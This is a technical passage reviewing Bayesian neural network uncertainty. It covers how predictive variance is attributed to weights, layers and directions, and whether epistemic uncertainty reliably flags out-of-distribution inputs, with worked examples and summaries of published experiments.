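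A high index in their study means that a storage error in that weight has a large effect on the output, not that the training data left the weight uncertain. We could apply the same method to posterior samples, but the indices would be harder to interpret because posterior weights are usually correlated.

The output was the predicted brightness of the spots, averaged over 5,000 test images. Portone and colleagues generated 50,000 random versions of the network. For each weight, they sorted the versions into 50 bins by the value of that weight and compared the variance of the output within the bins to its overall variance:

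$$\hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within bins}}{\text{overall variance}}$$

If the weight matters, the output varies less within a bin than overall. The same 50,000 versions of the network can be used for every weight, so the number of runs does not grow with its size.

With so many weights, small random errors in the estimates can add up to a large total. In a test with 1,000 inputs, the true indices summed to 0.35, but the positive estimates from 1,000 samples summed to 4.37. Portone and colleagues therefore keep only estimates that are clearly above the noise. They estimate the size of the noise from the negative values, since a true index cannot be negative.

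This left 209 of the 10,696 weights, with indices that summed to 0.96. The retained indices still contain noise, so Portone and colleagues warn against concluding that 2% of the weights explain 96% of the variance. A slightly looser cut-off gave a sum of 1.14, which is impossible for true first-order indices of independent weights, and a stricter one gave 0.90. The team has not yet tested how much the output would vary if the 209 weights were stored more precisely. There is stronger evidence that a few weights account for much of the variance, because the ten largest indices summed to 0.52 and the largest values hardly changed when the number of bins doubled.

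The result was quite different for a 14-layer image classifier with about 174,000 weights. The output was the network's accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which programming errors reduced from 89% to about 68%. Even with 750,000 samples, only 1,205 weights passed the cut-off, and their indices summed to 0.28. Portone and colleagues expect interactions to account for much of the rest, which is plausible for a network this deep. If they are right, a list of the most important individual weights would miss most of what makes the accuracy vary.

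### Redundant neurons

Weights can also be uncertain without making the predictions uncertain. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more hidden units than the true function needs. A needed unit with incoming weights $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ can split into two copies, one with its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$ and the other with its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - c}$. Because a ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged, the copies together give

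$$\sqrt{c}\,w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{c}\,w_1^\top x) + \sqrt{1-c}\,w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{1-c}\,w_1^\top x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top x)$$

The function is the same for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so no amount of data can determine $c$. A Gaussian prior cannot determine it either, because the sum of the squared weights is also the same.

Rügamer derives the distribution of $c$ that remains with unlimited data. For a network with one input, $c$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the needed unit has both weights equal to 1. Each of the four weights in the copies then has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/18. At $x = 1$ every network outputs exactly 1, so the epistemic variance is zero. However, the first-order formula for independent weights gives

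$$4 \cdot \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{18} \approx 0.099$$

and assigns a quarter of it to each weight. It has divided up uncertainty that does not exist. With the covariances included, the total falls to 0.014, and the remaining error comes from treating a curved relationship as a straight line.

Mean-field inference tends to settle near one value of $c$ and give much smaller variances, which makes the total more accurate, but the shares then depend on that value. If all four weights have the same variance, each copy accounts for 50% of the total at $c = 0.5$, but the split is 90% and 10% at $c = 0.9$, even though the function is the same.

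In Rügamer's experiments, where the true network had five hidden units, the variance of the predictions shrank towards zero as the training set grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, but the variance of the weights hardly changed. Rügamer counts this remaining weight variance as epistemic uncertainty. By the definition used here it is not, because the networks' predictions agree, so a weight should get no share of the uncertainty for it.

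Confusing the two can cause practical problems. Elastic weight consolidation is a method for learning a second task without forgetting the first, by penalising changes to weights that were important for the first task. In a network with 20 hidden units where five were enough, redundancy inflated the importance scores about sevenfold, which made the network too rigid. Correcting the scores lowered the error on the second task at all five penalty strengths that Rügamer tried. The importance scores measure how strongly the data constrain a weight rather than its share of the predictive variance, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about shares.

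### Interchangeable hidden units

Even without redundant units, the exact posterior does not distinguish one unit in a hidden layer from another. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the function the network computes, so the likelihood stays the same. The usual prior is also unchanged because it treats all units in a layer alike. Both arrangements therefore have equal posterior probability. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, write the posterior as an equal mixture over all such arrangements. A layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ arrangements.

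It follows that every unit in the layer has the same distribution and the same share of the uncertainty. For example, suppose that in one arrangement, unit A contributes 3 to the output with variance 0.4, and unit B independently contributes 1 with variance 0.1. The total variance is 0.5, of which A accounts for 80%. In the exact posterior, A's weights are in the first position half the time and in the second position the other half:

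| | One arrangement | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first position | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Variance of the second position | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Covariance | 0 | −1 |
| Total variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the first position | 80% | 50% |

The predictions are equally uncertain in both columns. The first unit causes 80% of the uncertainty in one arrangement, but not in the posterior.

Thiagarajan and colleagues' smallest example shows a related symmetry. Its network adds two sine waves, and reversing the signs of a wave's height, frequency and phase leaves the wave unchanged. For one of the waves, full HMC found a frequency of 4.00 and a height of 0.40, while mean-field inference found $-4.05$ and $-0.39$, which is nearly the same wave in a different mode.

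The approximations usually describe only one arrangement. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) discusses work that attributes some of mean-field inference's poor fits to its inability to represent the equivalent modes. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) found that variational inference that accounts for the symmetry had a larger advantage in wider networks, which have more of these modes. Sampling usually doesn't visit every arrangement either. Rügamer proves that, under some smoothness conditions, a single chain almost surely stays in one arrangement, and in the experiments the expected number of switches per chain was below one.

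We can calculate individual units' shares of the uncertainty from a single chain or a mean-field fit, but these shares describe only that fit. To compare them between runs, we first have to match the units, for example by the similarity of their incoming weights, because unit 7 in one run may correspond to unit 31 in another.

The argument does not apply to a network's inputs, because they have fixed meanings. We cannot swap the weights for blood pressure with those for age. The two-weight model has no hidden units, so its shares of 86% and 14% are unaffected. The argument also does not apply to Portone and colleagues' study, where each weight belongs to a physical device in a particular place.

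### Layers and directions

Swapping units doesn't move weights between layers, so summing the shares within each layer avoids the problem of interchangeable units. In the satellite network, eight of the ten largest indices were in the first layer. In the image classifier, one layer near the input contained 768 of the 1,205 retained weights and accounted for 0.24 of the 0.28. Layer totals could help an engineer decide which part of a chip to build more precisely.

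The pattern varies between problems, however. In Thiagarajan and colleagues' physics networks, one part processes the starting conditions and the other processes the location where a prediction is wanted. The part for the starting conditions mattered more on Burgers' equation, and the part for the location mattered more on the cone.

Layers also have a symmetry of their own. In a ReLU network, we can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight without changing the function. Consider $f = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ with a prior variance of 1 and one training example at $x = 1$ with noise variance 1. A Laplace approximation that ignores covariances, and estimates the curvature from the slopes, gives each weight the variance $\sigma_i^2 = 1/(g_i^2 + 1)$. At $x = 1$ the shares are:

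| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Epistemic variance | Share of first layer | Share of second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 80% |

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) attributes the dependence on parametrisation that Papamarkou and colleagues criticised to which of several equivalent settings the optimiser reaches. A Gaussian prior favours the first row because its weights have the smaller sum of squares, so full training should in theory remove the ambiguity. But Laurent and colleagues found that the small networks they trained with weight decay never reached the scaling with the smallest weights. Shares by layer are therefore more stable than shares by unit, but they still depend partly on how training went.

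Another option is to divide the variance among combinations of weights. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $v_k$ along which the weights vary without correlation, with variances $\lambda_k$. The first-order formula then becomes

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (g^\top v_k)^2$$

These shares are never negative and add up to the total even when the weights are correlated. In the model whose inputs were always equal, the directions are $a + b$ and $a - b$. The first accounts for all of the variance at $(1, 1)$, and the second for all of it at $(1, -1)$. This is more informative than assigning 50% each to $a$ and $b$, because it identifies the combination that the data did not determine. However, the directions change if we rescale the weights or move to another mode.

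We can remove that dependence by working with the outputs alone. Choose a set of inputs, run the sampled networks on all of them, and calculate the covariance matrix of the predictions:

$$K_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big(f(x_i; w),\ f(x_j; w)\big)$$

Each direction of $K$ is a pattern of predictions that change together. One pattern might raise the predicted risk for all older patients and lower it for all younger ones. Swapping units, rescaling weights or splitting a neuron leaves every output unchanged, so it doesn't affect $K$. Rügamer likewise concludes that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids non-identifiability.

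These patterns depend on which inputs we choose, and a small ensemble can reveal only a few of them, since five networks can disagree in at most four independent ways. The patterns are better for explaining the model's uncertainty, but we can't use them to choose which weights to sample or store precisely. Shares for individual weights are more useful for such engineering decisions about a particular network.

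### Prior width and other settings

The width of the prior also affects the uncertainty, but it is not one of the weights. The posterior describes what we know about the weights for a given prior, network size and training method, so none of the shares so far include uncertainty about those choices.

The choice of prior variance can matter more than any weight. In the three-weight model, $x_3$ is constant in the training data, so $w_3$ keeps its prior variance $\tau^2$, and we cannot use those data to determine which value of $\tau^2$ is right. If we hold the posteriors of the other two weights fixed, the epistemic variance at $(1, 2, 1)$ is $0.29 + \tau^2$. Raising $\tau^2$ from 0.1 to 10 increases this variance from 0.39 to 10.29 and the share due to $w_3$ from 26% to 97%.

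Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, measured the effects of seven hyperparameters on mean-field BNNs. They used two artificial datasets, one with a single input and one with two. For each dataset and each of two training objectives, they trained networks with 750 combinations of hyperparameters, fitted a statistical model to the results, and calculated Sobol indices from it. These indices divide up the variance in network performance across hyperparameter settings, not the variance of a prediction.

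They scored the uncertainty estimates with the interval score, which penalises prediction intervals for being wide and for missing the true value. The table shows the results for the usual Kullback–Leibler objective:

| Setting | One input: alone | One input: with interactions | Two inputs: alone | Two inputs: with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
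| Prior width | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Training steps | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Hidden units | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Emphasis on the prior | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Weight samples per step | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Prior mean | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step, had the largest effect in every comparison. An exact posterior would not depend on it, because it reflects neither the data nor prior beliefs. The prior width had almost no effect alone but a substantial effect combined with other settings. Individual effects account for only 0.39 of the variation with one input and 0.28 with two, so most of the variation comes from interactions between settings. Tuning one setting at a time is therefore likely to miss good combinations.

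The indices also depend on the ranges that Koermer and Klein chose. They varied the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 and the prior standard deviation by a factor of 10, which may explain part of the difference between the two parameters' indices. The best prior standard deviation was near 1 for the dataset with one input and at the bottom of the range for the other, so the study does not support a single default value.

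The test inputs in both datasets came from the same range as the training inputs. Within that range, the data can partly make up for a poor prior, so the study probably understates how much the prior width matters for inputs outside it.

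## Whether epistemic uncertainty must rise away from the training data

The argument for using a BNN to recognise unfamiliar inputs is that every plausible network has to fit the training data, so the networks agree wherever there were data. Elsewhere they disagree, because nothing forces them to agree. Epistemic uncertainty measures this disagreement, so it should be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones.

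It is fairly safe to assume that the networks agree near the data if there are enough data, but much less safe to assume that they disagree elsewhere, because they share an architecture and a prior, which also affect their predictions away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning think standard practice has obscured this. Papers on new approximation methods often include tests of OOD detection, which gives the impression that the exact posterior is a good detector. If it isn't, approximating it more closely won't improve detection.

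### Two models that stay certain

D'Angelo and Henning give a counterexample with only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range. Once there are enough data to identify $g$, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs outside that range.

For example, let $g(x) = 0$ and $h(x) = 1$ for all $x$, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 and equal prior probabilities. The epistemic variance starts at 0.25 everywhere. Each observation typically multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by about 2.7, so after ten observations they are around 22,000 to 1, and the epistemic variance is about 0.00005. It is the same at $x = 1{,}000$ as among the training data. Observations at any input settle the predictions at all inputs, unlike in Young's hidden-bit problem, where observations at one input could never settle the prediction at another.

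Epistemic uncertainty can fall away from the training data even in a common model, such as linear regression without an intercept. One example is $y = wx + \varepsilon$, with a prior variance of 1 for $w$, a noise variance of 0.5 and a single observation at $x = 10$. The posterior variance of $w$ is $1/(1 + 100/0.5) \approx 0.005$, so the epistemic variance at $x$ is about $0.005x^2$. This is 0.50 at the training point, 0.12 at $x = 5$ and exactly zero at $x = 0$, because every function in the model passes through the origin. The epistemic variance is lower at every input between −10 and 10 than at the training point.

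Adding an intercept with a prior variance of 1 raises the epistemic variance at $x = 0$ to 0.99 and leaves it at 0.50 at $x = 10$. Whether this model would flag $x = 0$ as unfamiliar therefore depends on whether the modeller included an intercept, a choice made before seeing any data.

Neural networks are far more flexible than either of these models, so some of the functions they can represent might always disagree away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning tested this with infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference, so they did not have to rely on an approximate posterior.

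### Infinitely wide networks

A network's output is a sum of contributions from its last hidden layer. If the prior makes the weights independent and shrinks their variance in proportion to the width of the layer, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the width grows. The network then becomes a Gaussian process, which we can describe with a kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. For regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, the epistemic variance at a new input $x^*$ is

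$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x^*) \mid \mathcal{D}] = k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x^*)\, k(x^*, x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the kernel and the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance at $x^*$, and the sum is how much the data reduce it.

The RBF kernel, a common choice for Gaussian processes, depends only on the distance between two inputs:

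$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

With this kernel, the prior variance is 1 everywhere. The sum consists of bumps centred on the training inputs, much like a kernel density estimate, which approximates the distribution of the inputs by placing a small Gaussian on each one. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the epistemic variance as roughly a constant minus $p(x)$. We want this behaviour from an OOD detector, although the comparison with a density is loose. With a noise variance of 0.02, ten observations at one input reduce the variance there to 0.002, and 100 observations reduce it to 0.0002. Both values are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so the variance is a good measure of whether there are data nearby but not of how many there are.

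The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network lacks both properties. With one input, one hidden layer and prior variances of 1, the prior variance of the output is $1.5 + x^2/2$, so it grows with distance from the origin. The kernel also depends on more than the distance between inputs. The prior correlation between the outputs at $x = 2$ and $x = 4$ is 0.95, but between those at $x = 2$ and $x = 0$ it is 0.72, although both pairs of inputs are 2 apart.

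The table shows the effect of training on one observation at $x = -2$ and one at $x = 2$, with a noise variance of 0.02 and $\ell = 1$:

| $x$ | RBF: before training | RBF: after | ReLU: before training | ReLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 9.5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 51.5 | 11.2 |

The inputs 0 and 4 are equally far from the nearest training point. The RBF kernel gives them almost the same variance, but under the ReLU kernel the variance at 0 is half that at 4. The ReLU network becomes more uncertain in the gap between the observations, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag 4 and miss 0.

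D'Angelo and Henning's experiments show the same pattern in two dimensions. They drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, centred at $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, 2)$. All the architectures tested predicted the targets well near the data, but their uncertainty elsewhere differed greatly. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high everywhere else. With the ReLU kernel, the region of low uncertainty did not match the clusters. In a second experiment, the data formed two concentric rings, and an OOD detector should flag both the centre and the space between the rings. The RBF kernel did this, but ReLU networks did not.

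D'Angelo and Henning also used HMC to sample the posteriors of finite-width networks, and even at moderate widths the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. Switching from regression to classification did not help the ReLU network. In these small experiments, the problem comes from the model and its prior, so a better approximation to the posterior would not fix it.

Networks that use a cosine instead of a ReLU have a kernel similar to the RBF kernel for most inputs. So do RBF networks, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own centre. But for inputs far from every centre, all the hidden units in an RBF network are inactive, so the sampled networks differ only in their biases and the uncertainty falls again. Spreading the centres more widely moves this drop further out.

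The modeller can also change the prior on the weights. D'Angelo and Henning give an example in which the same network fits the data well under two different priors but gives very different uncertainty away from the data. Some methods choose the weight prior so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel. The modeller must choose the region in which to enforce this match, and so must anticipate where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

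### Images and periodic functions

The RBF kernel works well in two dimensions because distance there is a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity. D'Angelo and Henning also tested it on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained each model on 1,000 images of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and used the other digits and pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

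The ReLU kernel, which has no theoretical justification as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.995 on clothing. The RBF kernel scored between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on $\ell$. On the other digits, the ReLU kernel scored 0.884, within the RBF kernel's range of 0.849 to 0.892. The ReLU kernel probably did well on clothing because these pictures usually have more bright pixels than digits, which puts them further from the origin, where the kernel's prior variance is higher. If so, the kernel was detecting brightness and would do worse on unfamiliar dark images.

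With an RBF kernel, the model's uncertainty depends on pixel-by-pixel distance from the training digits, and some pictures of clothing are closer to a training digit than some test digits are. If the length scale $\ell$ is small, the model is uncertain about many ordinary digits, and if it is large, the model is confident about some clothing. D'Angelo and Henning found no value that avoids both errors. A distance measure based on image content might help.

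They also suggest testing a detector in reverse, by generating inputs the model is certain about and checking whether they resemble the training data. This doesn't require choosing a set of OOD examples. Their ReLU model would do badly on this test, because the points with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

Low uncertainty far from the data can also be correct. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy observations of a sine wave, covering about two periods, with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel gave about half the squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029) because it included the fact that the function repeats. It also made the model as certain at $x = 1 + 2{,}000\pi$, about 6,284, as at $x = 1$.

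They call this a trade-off between generalisation and OOD detection. If the function repeats forever, the model is right to be certain at an input of 6,284, even though the training set contains nothing like it. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much is unknown about the output, and prior knowledge can reduce that without any data nearby. But the function may stop repeating outside the observed range, and the model would then be confidently wrong.

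### ReLU networks far from the data

The best theoretical evidence for BNNs as detectors concerns inputs at extreme distances. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $\delta$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The scores then grow in proportion to $\delta$, and an ordinary classifier's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, approaches 1 for almost every input.

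Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. If the score has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across the sampled networks, the confidence is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns scores into probabilities. Far from the data, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow in proportion to $\delta$. The fraction therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough. If these have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limit is at most

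$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the combination of weights that the model knows best.

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. Suppose we use the two-weight model's output as a classifier's score. Along the $x_2$ axis, the score has mean $-\delta$ and standard deviation $0.1\delta$, so the confidence approaches 0.9999999.

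Confidence can also rise on the way to its limit. If the score has mean $2\delta$ and standard deviation $\delta$, the confidence is 0.84 at $\delta = 1$ and 0.96 at $\delta = 10$. Total uncertainty falls with distance, from 0.62 bits at $\delta = 1$ to 0.16 bits in the limit, while the mutual information rises from 0.08 to 0.16 bits. In the limit, each sampled network assigns probability 1 to a single class, but about 2% of the networks choose a different class from the majority, so all the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. In this example, the epistemic term is a better warning than the total that an input is far from the training data.

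But epistemic uncertainty can also fall with distance from the training data. Along the $x_2$ axis of the two-weight model, the mutual information is 0.0014 bits at $\delta = 1$ and practically zero in the limit. The sampled networks' scores move further apart, but nearly all have the same sign, so their class probabilities converge.

Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 100. Ordinary two-class networks averaged at least 98.8% confidence on them, while networks with a Laplace approximation of the last layer averaged between 50.6% and 67.5%. They had chosen the prior variance partly by requiring low confidence on noise images, so this was an easier test than one with an unexpected kind of input. The theorem covers only two classes, and the result failed in one of their experiments with ten. There, the last-layer approximation for handwritten digits was still 99.9%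 confident on noise multiplied by 2,000. Treating all the layers as uncertain, with correlations between weights, reduced this to 55.6%.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process to the trained network to bring the limit down to complete uncertainty. The Gaussian process represents infinitely many extra ReLU units, and its variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. The mean score still grows only in proportion to $\delta$, so the fraction in the confidence formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Kristiadi et al. prove that the class probabilities become equal in the limit, for any number of classes.

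With an added variance of $\delta^3/3$, the example with mean $2\delta$ changes as follows:

| $\delta$ | Ordinary network | BNN | BNN with added process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The extra variance is designed to hardly change predictions near the data, so that the network keeps its accuracy. The guarantee therefore has little practical effect until the input is far away. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the same process to the network's hidden layers, where an unusual input may be further from the training data than its pixel values suggest. This improved detection of unusual inputs in their tests, but the proof still covers only the limit of infinite distance from the data.

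In these theorems, "far" means infinitely far from the origin in the limit, and unusual inputs need not be far away in this sense. A blurred photograph has pixel values in the same range as a sharp one, and an unusual patient's blood pressure is of the same order of magnitude as the average. The theorems also do not apply to a gap between two clusters of data. If the clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, the added process contributes least variance in the middle of the gap, where extra variance is most needed.

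### Directions the data never constrained

Some changes to an input do make the networks disagree, as the original argument predicts, but the disagreement can badly damage the predictions. This happens when an input that was constant in training changes. Izmailov and colleagues prove that it also happens when a test input violates any linear equation that all the training inputs satisfy, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, the corresponding combination of weights in every first-layer unit keeps its prior distribution. Violating the equation therefore changes the average prediction of a ReLU network as well as making it more uncertain.

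The same argument applies to convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, if the pixels within every patch satisfy a linear equation. It also implies that adding independent noise to each pixel should reduce accuracy more than rotating or shifting the image, because noise breaks such equations while rotation and shifts mostly preserve them. Experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, convolutional BNNs sampled with HMC were more accurate than a deep ensemble on unaltered photographs, but less accurate than even a single ordinary network on every kind of noise. On handwritten digits with simulated fog, one BNN did no better than random guessing, while the deep ensemble was over 90% accurate.

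Methods that need less compute are often more accurate under such changes, because deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout stay close to ordinary training, which ignores directions the training data don't constrain. Good accuracy on altered images is therefore weak evidence that a method approximates the posterior well. The method may be accurate because it leaves out disagreement that the exact posterior contains.

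Whether this disagreement is useful depends on how it is used. High uncertainty on an image with strange noise is helpful if a doctor reviews every uncertain case, but if the system acts on the average prediction regardless, it would be better to ignore the noise. Izmailov and colleagues' prior has little variance in unconstrained directions, so the noise has little effect on predictions. D'Angelo and Henning compare this prior to the periodic kernel because both encode in advance how predictions should extend beyond the training data.

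### Gaps between clusters

Approximate inference can remove uncertainty that the exact posterior has. Monte Carlo dropout has a limit similar to the mean-field result on gaps between clusters. Foong and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so the variance at any point between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. Changing the prior or the optimiser cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every distribution that dropout can represent.

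Deeper networks could represent the missing uncertainty, but in Foong and colleagues' experiments both methods often gave a standard deviation between two clusters that was about ten times too small, and adding layers did not correct this. When they started training from a mean-field solution that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, training removed it. The training objective itself led away from a good solution, so the problem was not just the optimiser failing to find one.

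Farquhar and colleagues did obtain raised uncertainty in a gap in the training data, using a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this uncertainty as significant but lower than with HMC. In that experiment, they tuned the balance between the prior and the data over values from 0.1 to 100. Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance, which may explain part of the disagreement.

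The ship's turbine data show the harm this can do. Foong and colleagues started with five examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the example with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the final test error with the error from adding random examples instead. The data are standardised, so always predicting zero would give an error near 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: by variance | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: by variance | Four hidden layers: random |
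|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance reduced the error to about a third with exact inference in the infinitely wide network, but made it six times larger with mean-field inference in a network with one hidden layer. The mean-field network never selected examples from the clusters closest to the centre of the data, because its variance there was already low. D'Angelo and Henning consider the infinitely wide network's ReLU kernel unsuitable for OOD detection, but it was still very useful for choosing data.

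Ordinary test sets do not reveal the problem. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, sorted standard regression datasets by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. Mean-field inference had been among the best methods on random test sets, but on the held-out middle of the energy efficiency and turbine datasets it failed about as badly as an ordinary network. The ordinary network scored dozens or hundreds of nats below a Laplace approximation that kept all the correlations between weights and treated the network as linear in them. The Laplace method did not fail this way on any of the datasets, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so it suits only small networks. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) instead approximates the distribution over functions directly, and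 its model also stayed uncertain between two clusters of data.

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods with HMC on small problems. On a regression problem with only two training points in the middle of the range, eight of the ten underestimated the uncertainty there. The exceptions were an ensemble and a version of HMC that uses part of the data at each step.

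They also found that choosing between methods by their average log-likelihood on test data, a common practice, can favour the wrong one. On a smooth curve with no training data between −1 and 1, HMC and a method with independent Gaussian weights gave the same mean prediction, but HMC was much less certain in the gap. The mean happened to be accurate there, so the other method scored better (−0.25 against −0.42), even though its uncertainty reflected the gap less well.

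## How well uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs in tests

A network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs has to be tested empirically, because its epistemic uncertainty depends on the prior, the architecture and the approximation to the posterior. The usual test is to train a network on one dataset, mix new inputs from that dataset with inputs from a different one, and check how well the network's uncertainty separates the two groups.

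### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, such as its mutual information, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The AUROC is the fraction of OOD-familiar pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score, counting ties as half, so we can calculate it without choosing a threshold. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score by 100 would not change the AUROC.

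Another common measure is the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly on this measure. For example, a detector that recognises half of the OOD inputs perfectly but cannot tell the other half from familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.75 and misses 47.5% of the OOD inputs. If the familiar and OOD scores instead follow two Gaussians with equal variance, a detector with the same AUROC misses 76%.

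The number of false alarms depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but neither measure does. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 100,000 patients, of whom 100 are OOD. The scores in each group follow a Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 for familiar patients and 2.33 for OOD patients. The AUROC is then 0.95, which is good by the standards of most tests below.

| Familiar patients accepted | False alarms | OOD patients caught | OOD patients missed | Alarms that are false |
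|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 75 | 25 | 98.5% |
| 99% | 999 | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 22 | 78 | 82% |

Doctors who saw 66 false alarms for every real one would probably start ignoring all of them. The strictest threshold produces a manageable number of alarms, but most are still false, and it misses most of the OOD patients.

If half of the patients were OOD, only 6% of the alarms at the 95% threshold would be false. Many test sets are roughly half OOD. Toure and Stephens, for example, tested a BNN that predicts deaths in intensive care. Their test set had about 4,500 familiar patients and 5,400 newborns.

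### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs, however well we estimate it. This uncertainty measures how unclear it is which of the known classes fits an input. It can be high for a familiar input that is hard to label, and the network can confidently assign an input from a new class to a known one.

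When tested on dogs, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently labelled many of them as trucks. Its confidence covered nearly the same range for dogs as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. The network had learned only the features that distinguish cars from trucks, and some dogs happened to have the truck features.

Networks also make the opposite mistake, which is to be uncertain about familiar images because they are ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, such as a desk with a lamp on it, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The networks were about as uncertain about the ambiguous photographs as about the unfamiliar ones, and uncertainty separated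 the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Fourteen image classifiers were tested on ImageNet-OOD, on photographs of plants and animals, and on close-ups of textures. The threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. With the highest class probability as the score, the classifiers missed an average of 66.5% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. With three other scores calculated from the same outputs, they missed over 60%. Larger models did better. A standard 50-layer network missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD, while a far larger one, pre-trained on images from the internet, missed 56%.

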